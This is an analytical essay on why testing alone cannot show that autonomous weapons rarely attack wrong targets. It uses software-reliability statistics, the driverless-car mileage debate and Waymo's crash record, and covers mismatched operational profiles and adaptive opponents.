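At the strict end of their range, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means an average of one failure in ten billion hours. One computer would take more than a million years to fail, on average, and a test of ten thousand computers would take 114 years to produce its first failure. By the rule of three, those ten thousand computers would have to run for 342 years without a failure to bound the rate at this level. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

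So far they had treated the program as a closed box. They then examined two popular methods to see whether testers could do better by using knowledge of how the program works inside.

One way to estimate reliability is to record how it improves as engineers find and remove bugs, and to project the trend forward. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as they removed bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to these figures and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued perfectly.

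The other method is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output, so that the system errs only if at least two versions err together. If each version errs once in a million runs and the errors are independent, two versions will err together about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could measure each version's error rate and multiply the rates.

That calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, but people who write programs for the same task tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that such experiments apply only to fairly unreliable programs, but they see no way to test the assumption for very reliable ones. Suppose each version fails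 once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one. Ruling out joint failures directly would take as much testing as before.

The same problem would affect a weapon whose camera and radar had to agree before it fired. If neither had learned to recognise an unusual type of ferry, their agreement would add little protection.

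Butler and Finelli claimed that nobody can establish by experiment that software is extremely reliable, not that such software cannot exist. They saw two unappealing options, which were to accept a less demanding target or to "give up the notion of experimental quantification".

Butler and Finelli's argument is less decisive for a claim as mild as one error in 10,000 shots. A computer test could easily check that rate, since a program that takes a tenth of a second per case could run 30,000 cases in 50 minutes. They note that testers can measure even very low failure rates if a system receives few inputs in use and each test runs quickly. A missile that makes one important decision per flight might qualify. But someone must still judge whether each decision was right, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than running the program, and the artificial cases must resemble what the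 missile would meet in war.

### Is the bound too pessimistic?

A bound of 7.2% after forty perfect shots seems too pessimistic to many people. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson make this complaint about the rule of three in medicine. A doctor who reads that the risk could be as high as 3/n also wants to know the most likely risk, which is usually much closer to zero.

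The usual estimate of an error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of trials. After forty shots without an error, this gives zero, but forty shots are too few to show that the rate is zero. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) instead, which approximately minimises the largest expected error in the estimate. In one of their examples, a hospital with a 1% risk of preventable death from sepsis changes its treatment and then sees no such deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, so the hospital cannot conclude that the risk has fallen. Their estimate is 0.8%, which suggests a small improvement.

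For a weapon with forty shots and no failures, their formula gives a failure rate of 1%. This figure is reasonable for a planner who is choosing between two weapons and would lose about as much by a mistake in either direction. Comparing the 7.2% bound for one weapon with a best estimate for its rival would be wrong, because the weapon with the bound would look worse whatever the true failure rates were.

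They also warn that combining several bounds makes the result more pessimistic. Suppose a missile can err in ten ways, and 300 clean trials test for all ten at once. The bound on the rate of each error is 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 10%. But because no error of any kind occurred in the 300 trials, the correct bound on the total rate is also 1%.

These are good reasons to use the bound carefully, but they don't make it wrong as a limit on how bad the weapon could be. A minister who must promise a neutral country that its ships are safe needs to know that limit, and even a quite bad weapon could fire forty shots without a failure.

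If no trial fails, the best estimate of the error rate also depends entirely on the number of trials. After forty shots without an error, it is 1% whether the missile is perfect or is dangerous and was lucky. To bring it down to one in 10,000, testers would still need 4,000 shots without an error, which would use about $20 billion worth of LRASMs.

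## What does the argument about driverless cars show, and does it carry over to weapons?

Developers of driverless cars face the same statistical problem as weapon testers, but they have far more data. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 Americans drove nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Human drivers cover about 70 times that distance per death on average, so the absence of deaths in Google's tests was very little evidence that its cars were as safe.

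### How many miles would be enough?

The rule of three implies that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real driverless cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so testers may prefer to measure the death rate rather than only bound it. To estimate it within 20% with 95% confidence, they would need to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²). If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

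Proving that the cars are slightly better than people is harder still. Suppose that they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the cars 43, a gap just large enough to be convincing. Half the time, luck would make the gap smaller and the cars would fail the test. To have an 80% chance of passing, they would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet about 500 years. If they were only 5% better, they would need to drive 215 billion miles.

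| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

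Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing a car to the public. They recommended gathering other kinds of evidence, such as simulation, and running closely watched pilot studies with a few cars before wider use. They also called their figures optimistic because they had treated the human death rate as exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that was safer than human drivers when tested might not stay safer as human driving improved.

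Cars that are about as safe as human drivers, or a little safer, would need billions of miles of testing. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would need far fewer. If testers allowed at most one death in 435 million miles, it would have a 92% chance of passing. The calculation is the same as for a weapon ten times as safe as required.

### The record to 2026

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has since come close to the 275 million miles that the simplest test requires. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas through June 2026. It drove more than 50 million of those miles between April and June, a distance the imaginary fleet would have needed over two years to cover.

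Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. The counts below follow from its published percentages.

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
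| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

All three differences are statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would very rarely produce them. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but other work has found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems, reports that Kusano and colleagues, in peer-reviewed research for Waymo, found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, analyzed about 50 million miles itself and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the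 police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68% figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The best evidence on property damage comes from insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, against people driving the newest cars. This partly answers some critics' objection that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows the value of automatic braking.

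Some comparisons remain inconclusive. Waymo's reductions in head-on crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag are not yet statistically significant. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small. There is no reliable human crash rate for the most minor collisions. The data also come from a limited operational profile. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison.

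The most important gap in Waymo's record is deaths. The company does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a significant result. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Even if no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash, the record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The national rate is also only a rough standard for city streets. When Waymo was giving some 50,000 paid rides a week, the engineer Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. It now gives more than 500,000 a week, so an answer could come much sooner, at least if its cars are as much safer than human drivers as the injury figures suggest.

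All of this evidence came from cars already in service. Waymo did not have hundreds of millions of driverless miles when it first sent cars out without drivers. It used a safety case (an assurance case for a car) to judge each version of its software ready, and it describes the crash data as "retrospective validation" of that judgement. Waymo's success therefore doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's argument that nobody could get such proof by driving before release.

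### Does the argument misuse failure statistics?

Soon after the RAND report appeared, the website Driverless Future called its statistical argument untenable. One complaint was that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes, not deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is fair, but fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, so the correction raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million.

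The site also objected to measuring exposure in miles. About a quarter of American driving takes place on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal crashes happen there, so a company can collect low-risk miles quickly. It suggested counting something more closely tied to risk, such as the intersections a car passes. Waymo now partly addresses this problem by excluding freeways and giving more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

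The site's main objection was that Kalra and Paddock had considered deaths separately from less serious crashes. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and minor crashes are common enough to count within a few million miles. Testers could then learn a good deal about the risk of fatal crashes from minor ones, without waiting for anyone to die.

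The data so far support this prediction. The large fall in injury crashes was visible after 7.1 million miles, and later data showed an even larger fall in serious injuries. But the share of injury crashes that are serious differs between machines and people. In Waymo's comparison, about one in 18 injury crashes causes a serious injury or death for human drivers, against roughly one in 61 for Waymo. The difference happens to favour the machine, but nobody could have calculated it from minor crashes alone. The reductions also vary widely by type of crash, from 96% at intersections to 48% for rear-end crashes. Using a car's record on common crashes to support a claim about deaths therefore requires separate evidence about how the two are related.

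Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, make the same distinction. They agree with Kalra and Paddock that direct proof, free of assumptions, is largely infeasible, but they accept indirect arguments whose assumptions have been carefully checked. Using German figures, they estimated how many camera images people would have to label to test directly whether a car's vision software was safe enough. On the most favourable assumptions, which include requiring the car to be ten times safer than human drivers, the labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

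They also tested the popular shortcut of using several vision programs and relying on them not to all fail at once. They trained neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks, varying the training data and the networks' design. Even the most different networks tended to fail on the same images, with a correlation of about 0.6, where independent errors would give zero. Feeding the networks data from different simulated sensors helped, but not enough to reduce the number of tests as much as independent errors would. Butler and Finelli had raised the same doubt about conventional software in 1993.

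Another objection was that a driverless car doesn't have a fixed failure rate. When one car crashes, engineers can correct the software in every car, or the company can ground the whole fleet. Both measures limit the harm a bad car can do after release, but they don't show how safe it is beforehand. A correction also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, which were driven with different software. Waymo pools the miles of many software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each, so its record describes an average of past versions rather than the one now on the road.

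*Driverless Future* was right that keeping a safer car off the road until someone proves its safety could lead to more deaths than releasing it early, because people die in ordinary cars every day.

### From cars to weapons

The arithmetic carries over to weapons unchanged. Testers need about 3/p error-free trials whether p is a rate per mile or per shot, so the safer the system is, the harder its error rate is to measure. The need for evidence other than trials carries over too. Waymo's solution mostly doesn't carry over, because it was to release the product gradually and learn its failure rate from use.

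In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Mary Cummings (2026) of George Mason University expects weapons that use AI to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars. These include perceiving things that are not there, handling uncertainty badly, and latent failures, which stay hidden until an unusual situation triggers them. She argues that real-world testing is essential for finding latent failures and that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She recommends that governments build physical test ranges for AI and agree on common evaluation methods, and she prefers strict testing to an outright ban.

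She makes a strong case that test ranges find faults, but they do much less to bound the rate of the faults that remain. Driverless cars have met rare situations by driving hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic, and no range can give a missile comparable exposure. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American research organisation CNA, lists the inability of current test procedures to evaluate AI systems as a serious risk that is not commonly recognised.

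Driverless cars build up a record through ordinary daily use, and Waymo has reported driving more than four million miles a week. Most missiles are kept in storage and fly only once. The analogy works better for defensive weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot, which can monitor friendly and civilian aircraft for months. But in peacetime they rarely encounter the mix of real attacks and friendly traffic in which Patriot made its errors in 2003.

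Since 2021, a US federal order has required driverless-car companies to report crashes, defined as any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's cars were in 797 such crashes in six months. Their sensors record what happened, and police, insurers and injured people keep their own records. Comparison is still difficult. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to judge which reported crashes an ordinary driver would have mentioned to the police, and it kept only 22% of 736. It also couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because they don't have to disclose their mileage. Similar records would be harder to get for weapons, because a missile usually destroys itself along with its target, often in territory the enemy controls, and armed forces have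 reasons to keep the details secret.

Kalra and Paddock could use a human baseline of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles because the United States has counted both deaths and miles for decades. The figure has its faults, but it gives developers a target and lets outsiders check whether they have reached it. Armed forces have no comparable figure for how often soldiers attack the wrong target per engagement decision, so nobody can yet calculate how many trials it would take to show that a weapon is as safe as a person.

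American drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, which is why testing for injuries takes millions of miles and testing for deaths takes hundreds of millions. To shorten the testing of a weapon in the same way, testers would need to count its minor failures. The best candidates are near misses, such as a seeker briefly classifying a ferry as a warship and then correcting itself. Driverless Future proposed something similar for cars, where engineers can study dangerous situations long before one ends in a crash. If near misses were 70 times as common as wrong attacks, showing that a weapon makes fewer than one wrong attack in 10,000 shots might take about 430 trials without a near miss, instead of 30,000 without a wrong attack. But nobody has enough wrong attacks on record to establish the ratio.

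The rate of ordinary misses is a poor substitute for the rate of catastrophic errors and can even mislead. If engineers lower the threshold at which a seeker attacks, it will probably miss fewer warships and hit more ferries, so its performance on the test range will improve while its rate of catastrophic errors gets worse.

Waymo could release its driverless cars gradually, starting in one city, watching the results and then expanding. If a car made a serious mistake, the company could stop the service, and passengers would use other transport. An army can also start with a few weapons in a quiet area, but it would learn little there about how they would perform in a major war. In such a war, commanders who depend on the weapons may be unwilling to withdraw them after one wrong attack, especially if they have nothing to replace them.

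Pedestrians and other drivers sometimes behave badly, but they generally gain nothing from a crash, and most try to avoid one. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible exception. The traffic Waymo's cars meet next month will therefore probably resemble last month's, so a good record is a fair guide to future performance. An enemy, however, gains when a weapon misses, and may gain even more when it sinks a neutral ferry. A good record therefore gives the enemy a reason to look for situations in which the weapon fails.

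## What if the trials do not resemble the war?

Even if no enemy tries to fool it, an autonomous weapon will meet a different mix of situations in war than in its trials. Its failure rate can then far exceed the bound from the trials, although the weapon has not changed.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who shows it 900 dogs and 100 cats will measure 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy on random photographs would be 90.7%.

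That ratio of dogs to cats is the software's operational profile. The profile of an anti-ship missile would include the kinds of vessel it encounters, the weather, the light and the traffic, and how often each combination occurs. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, stress that field tests of driverless cars must match the cars' operational profile as well as last long enough. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that the probability of testing a given case must equal the probability that it occurs in real use.

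An average over the profile can also hide who the errors affect. Wiesbrock imagines a driverless train that is allowed to fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. It fails to detect one in ten billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement. A missile could similarly have a low average error rate but make nearly all its errors against one neutral country's fishing boats.

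### Nobody has the profile of a future war

A driverless taxi company can learn its profile by recording traffic in its city, but an army preparing for war does not know where or in what season it will fight. Civilian traffic also changes when fighting starts, as some ferries stop running, others carry refugees and merchant ships take new routes. Commanders may use the weapon for tasks nobody anticipated during testing. Patriot's automatic procedures, for example, suited a different war from the one fought in Iraq.

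In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018, paper P-9116), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues consider more broadly machines that build an internal model of their surroundings and work out their own courses of action. They wrote the paper for the Pentagon's developmental test office while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. What such a machine does next depends on its sensor readings, the contents of its memory and its mission, which combine in so many ways that testers cannot try even a representative sample. Random sampling does not solve the problem, because testers would have to know how often each combination occurs, and those frequencies are probably unknown "even in the absence of an adversary".

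They make an exception for simple machines such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. Few quantities affect the result, so ordinary testing works well. By that standard, the Phalanx gun, which picks targets by speed and course, should be easier to test than a missile that has to tell a warship from a ferry. But even with Phalanx, nobody knows in advance which friendly aircraft will be flying nearby.

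For complex machines, Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching for situations that cause trouble and recording the machine's internal steps. Engineers could then tell whether the machine misidentified an object, or identified it correctly but chose the wrong action. This would help them repair faults, but it would not give a failure rate.

### Testers choose their shots

The textbook bound assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the operational profile. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists this among the assumptions for such a bound, together with perfect scoring. Missile testers rarely choose trials this way. With only a few dozen shots, they usually try to cover as many conditions as possible, such as day and night, calm and rough seas, and near and distant targets. This is a good way to learn how each condition affects the missile, but a rare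 condition may get as many shots as a common one.

Suppose testers fire 60 shots, five in each of 12 conditions, and see no errors. If they treat these as 60 random draws, the bound on the error rate is 4.9%, which is fair if wartime shots are spread equally across the 12 conditions. But suppose 60% of wartime shots are fired in one condition, a crowded strait at night. Only five of the trials apply there, and with no errors they give a bound of 45%. A missile with this test record could still err in 45% of its shots in the strait and never elsewhere, in which case it would attack the wrong target in 27% of all its wartime shots.

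*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a method for calculating a bound when the test profile differs from the profile in use. Bishop and Povyakalo write that realistic testing would give each class of situation a number of tests proportional to its frequency. Even then, there would be some selection within each class, because testers fire when the range is free and the weather allows. Five "night" shots, for example, may all take place on clear nights.

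### Situations that nobody tested

Adjusting the weights cannot help with a situation that has no trials. Suppose testers fly a missile's seeker over shipping lanes under an aircraft, and it examines 3,000 civilian vessels without selecting any as a target. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% per vessel.

Now suppose that a share u of the civilian vessels the missile meets in war is of a kind that never appeared in the trials. Its failure rate in the field is then

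p = (1 − u) × (rate on tested kinds) + u × (rate on untested kinds)

The trials limit the rate on tested kinds to some bound b. They contain no information about the rate on untested kinds, which could be as high as 1. The field bound is therefore

p ≤ (1 − u)b + u

If u is 2%, the bound is 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or 2.1%, about 21 times as high as the test bound.

| Clean trials | Bound if u = 0 | Bound if u = 0.1% | Bound if u = 2% |
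|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 2.01% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10% | 2.0% |

More trials with the same kinds of vessel soon stop helping, because the bound can never fall below u, the share of vessels in the war that are of an untested kind. To claim at most one error in 10,000 vessels by this method, testers would need to know that fewer than one vessel in 10,000 will be of an untested kind.

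If testers had grounds to believe that the missile attacks at most a tenth of unfamiliar vessels, rather than all of them as assumed so far, the bound would be 0.3%. The trials could not provide those grounds, and machines do sometimes fail almost every time in a particular situation. Sparrow and colleagues describe two accidents in which a Tesla on its semi-autonomous Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck at 60 miles per hour. The car's radar gave so many false alarms about stationary objects that its designers made the system ignore such objects and left the driver to avoid them. Thousands of miles of driving in moving traffic might never have revealed this danger.

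### Trials that repeat one another

The 3,000 examinations may also provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show an invented log from a driverless car's safety monitor. It records six successive decisions made as the distance to an object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. Treating these as six independent trials would mean counting much the same situation six times. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for such decisions.

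Salako and Zhao give several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that cause a failure often resemble one another, and a system that starts to receive them may go on receiving them for a while. For the seeker, a fog bank that obscures one ferry will probably obscure the next one too. A first failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause others.

Suppose that the 3,000 examinations came from 30 flights, with 100 vessels on each. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for data that come in groups:

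effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. If ρ is 0.1, the effective number of trials is 3,000/10.9, or about 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If every flight produced either all errors or none, ρ would be 1, and the 3,000 examinations would count as 30 independent trials, with a bound of 9.5%.

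The 1.1% is approximate, because the correction was designed for averages and the exact bound depends on how the errors cluster as well as on the correlation. For instance, if each flight has its own error rate, and these rates vary enough to produce a correlation of 0.1, the bound is about 0.4%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no errors to compare. They would have to use something else, such as how the seeker's confidence scores vary between flights.

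If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a long record without failures can even lower her confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. She needs to show only that it fails at most once in 10,000, but she suspects that the results may be correlated. As tests without a failure accumulate, the lowest confidence she can justify rises at first and then falls. A million tests without a failure would be very unlikely even from a system that failed once in 100,000 uses, so she has reason to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the scorers are missing failures.

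If the system might have no faults at all, clean tests do not lower the assessor's confidence, but there may be a limit to how far they can raise it. By their formula, an assessor who starts out 70% confident that there are no faults, and 10% confident that the results are positively correlated, can never justify more than about 87.5% confidence from clean tests alone.

### A thousand copies of one program

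Testing more copies of a weapon can reveal manufacturing defects, but copies that run the same software will usually respond to the same situation in the same way. If testers show an unusual ferry to a thousand missiles, they have tested the software roughly once. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training may produce "coherent failures" across a whole force, possibly at the same time.

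Suppose an army keeps 1,000 armed drones on patrol, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a wrong attack on any given day. On average, the fleet makes one wrong attack every ten days. If the errors are independent, a day with four or more wrong attacks happens about once every 700 years. If they all come from a shared flaw that a rare situation triggers across the fleet, the fleet goes about 27 years on average without a wrong attack, and then all 1,000 drones make one on the same day.

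In the second case, the fleet has a 69% chance of completing ten years without an error. An analyst who counted those years as 3.65 million independent drone-days would calculate a bound of less than one in a million, over a hundred times lower than the true rate.

### Estimating what the trials missed

The mixture bound requires a value for u, the share of encounters of an untested kind. Statisticians estimate such shares with the Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist has recorded n animals, the estimated chance that the next one will belong to a new species is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species she has seen exactly once.

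This works because each animal in her records can be treated as if it were the latest observation. Its species would have been new if it appears nowhere else in the records, so the share of such animals approximates the chance that one more observation would bring a new species. If 60 of the 3,000 vessels in the seeker's trials were of kinds that appeared only once, the estimate of u would be 60/3,000, or 2%.

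Testers can check the estimate by fixing their list of known kinds and continuing to fly. If the next 150 vessels all belong to kinds on the list, the testers can be 95% confident that no more than 2% of vessels are of new kinds. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 vessels in a row with nothing new, as many as they would need to bound the failure rate directly. These observations all come from peacetime shipping, and the estimator is valid only if past and future observations are random draws from the same population, so testers cannot use it to predict what will be new in a war.

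The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) adapt the idea to machine learning by asking how much of a system's use falls in conditions with too few examples. They divided one set of recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, then into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and movement intensity. The share of use in poorly covered conditions grew each time. When they divided another set of recordings still more finely, about 95% of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

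Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence that poor coverage is common to many fields. This is weak evidence because they chose how finely to divide the data. A tester who recorded each vessel only as "ship" would estimate that nothing is missing, while one who recorded every detail of angle, light and paint would find that every vessel is new. They also calculated the shares from observed frequencies, which give zero weight to any condition that never appeared.

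*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) counts kinds of failure instead of kinds of situation. Its method bounds the chance that the next trial will produce a failure unlike any seen so far. Testers can check the bound after every trial and stop once it is low enough, a practice that would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. They can also treat a failure as already seen if an existing repair would prevent it, so an error need not force them to restart testing, provided the repair works.

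The researchers tried the method on records of AI agents that write software, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When another AI model did much of the scoring, they needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. A similar tradeoff would make missile testing more expensive, because it would require more shots, and a shot costs far more than scoring it.

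The method offers little for a weapon that has not failed in its trials. Every kind of failure is still unseen, so the chance of an unseen failure is the failure rate p, and the method's bound on it is always above 3/n. The method also assumes that the trials are random draws from the situations in actual use, or that testers know how the two differ and that the difference is limited. This assumption fails if a situation that occurs in war had no chance of appearing in the trials. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. Sampling cannot bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

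### Writing down the expected war

Armed forces can at least state which war they have assumed. Wiesbrock proposes a way to do this for driverless trains. A modeller lists the features that matter, such as track, signals and weather, and estimates how often each occurs. She also describes how they affect one another, for example that fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. A program then calculates the probability of every combination and uses those probabilities to draw test cases. Testers can also sort old results into the same classes and reweight them, as in the cats and dogs example, but they must then recalculate the confidence level.

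Planners could describe several possible wars, such as a blockade in open water and a battle in a crowded strait, calculate a bound on the weapon's error rate for each, and report the highest. A minister could then compare the bounds to see how much the claim depends on where the fighting takes place.

Wiesbrock's method assumes that the list of features is complete and that the system's failure rate is about the same throughout each class. He concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly refine the classes systematically until the rate is that uniform, but argues that a rough model is better than none. His experiments support this when the alternative is to cover combinations without regard to their frequency. But a situation the planners did not think of has zero probability in every war they describe, so it cannot raise any of the bounds.

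## Why does an adaptive opponent break the bound?

An opponent at war can look for the situations in which a weapon errs and create them, rather than wait for them to arise by chance. The engineer Robert Marks writes in Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI in War* that enemies have always looked for the contingency that a weapon's designers did not consider. The same weapon can therefore have very different failure rates against different opponents.

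### A failure rate for each opponent

Suppose a missile can meet several kinds of situation. Let e(s) be the probability that it makes a catastrophic engagement error in situation s, and f(s) the share of its encounters that involve that situation. Its failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of the one multiplied by the other:

p = Σ f(s) × e(s)

The error probabilities e(s) are properties of the missile, but the frequencies f(s) are not. Weather and merchant shipping determine some of them. The opponent determines others, such as how often the missile meets a decoy or a warship sheltering behind a ferry. If a stands for the opponent's behaviour, the failure rate is a function of a:

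p(a) = Σ f(s, a) × e(s)

In the invented example below, the missile and its software are the same in the trials and in the war.

| Situation | Error probability | Share of encounters in trials | Share of encounters in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0 | 98.9% | 50% |
| Decoys | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Warship close behind a ferry | 40% | 0.1% | 20% |
| **Failure rate** | | **1 in 2,000** | **1 in 12** |

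With enough trials, testers could establish the rate of one in 2,000 very precisely, but only for the opponent they had simulated. An opponent who could create any situation at will would choose the one with the largest error probability in the table, and the failure rate would rise to that probability, however rare the situation was in peacetime.

Hit rates depend on the opponent in the same way. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukrainian forces first used it, but only about 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

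### Selection

An odd combination of hull shape, sun angle and radar echo, for example, might make the missile attack the wrong ship every time but arise by chance in only one encounter in a million. The probability that 3,000 random trials all miss this combination is (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or 99.7%. If they do, and the missile makes no other errors, the testers would calculate a bound of 0.1%. That bound would be correct, because the true rate in random encounters is a thousand times lower.

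Now suppose an opponent discovers the condition and can create it in one encounter in ten. The condition becomes 100,000 times as frequent, and the failure rate rises by the same factor to 10%, a hundred times the testers' bound. Over 5,000 encounters, the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 0.005 to 500, even though the missile has not changed.

The testers would have needed about three million random trials for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. The opponent does not have to search at random, because it can take apart a captured missile, work out what its sensors respond to and watch how it behaves in battle. It would look for flaws it could trigger deliberately, like the one that made Tesla's Autopilot hit stationary fire trucks. Anyone who wanted to cause a crash of that kind could park a truck in a fast lane.

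Testers can search for flaws too, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated car. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) recommends treating the test environment as a "thinking adversary" that the system learns to counter as the search goes on. It adds that experts must then judge how likely the conditions that defeat the system are to occur. The armed forces can accept a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C, for instance.

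That advice is sound for weather, which no opponent controls, but risky for anything an opponent can build or stage, because the opponent will make a useful condition common, however rare it used to be.

The opponent also has the easier search, since it needs only one flaw that the testers missed. Suppose a missile has 100 flaws. The testers find and repair each with probability 90%, and the opponent finds each with probability 50%. If the two searches are independent, each flaw has a 5% chance of being missed by the testers and found by the opponent. The chance that the opponent finds at least one flaw the testers missed is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the testers found and repaired each flaw with probability 99%, it would still be 39%. Flaws that are hard for testers to find are probably hard for opponents too, which would make these figures too high. But the opponent can keep searching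 after testing ends, for as long as the missile is in service.

### Repetition

In a war, an opponent may learn from the first error how to cause the next, so an error that would otherwise stay rare may become more frequent.

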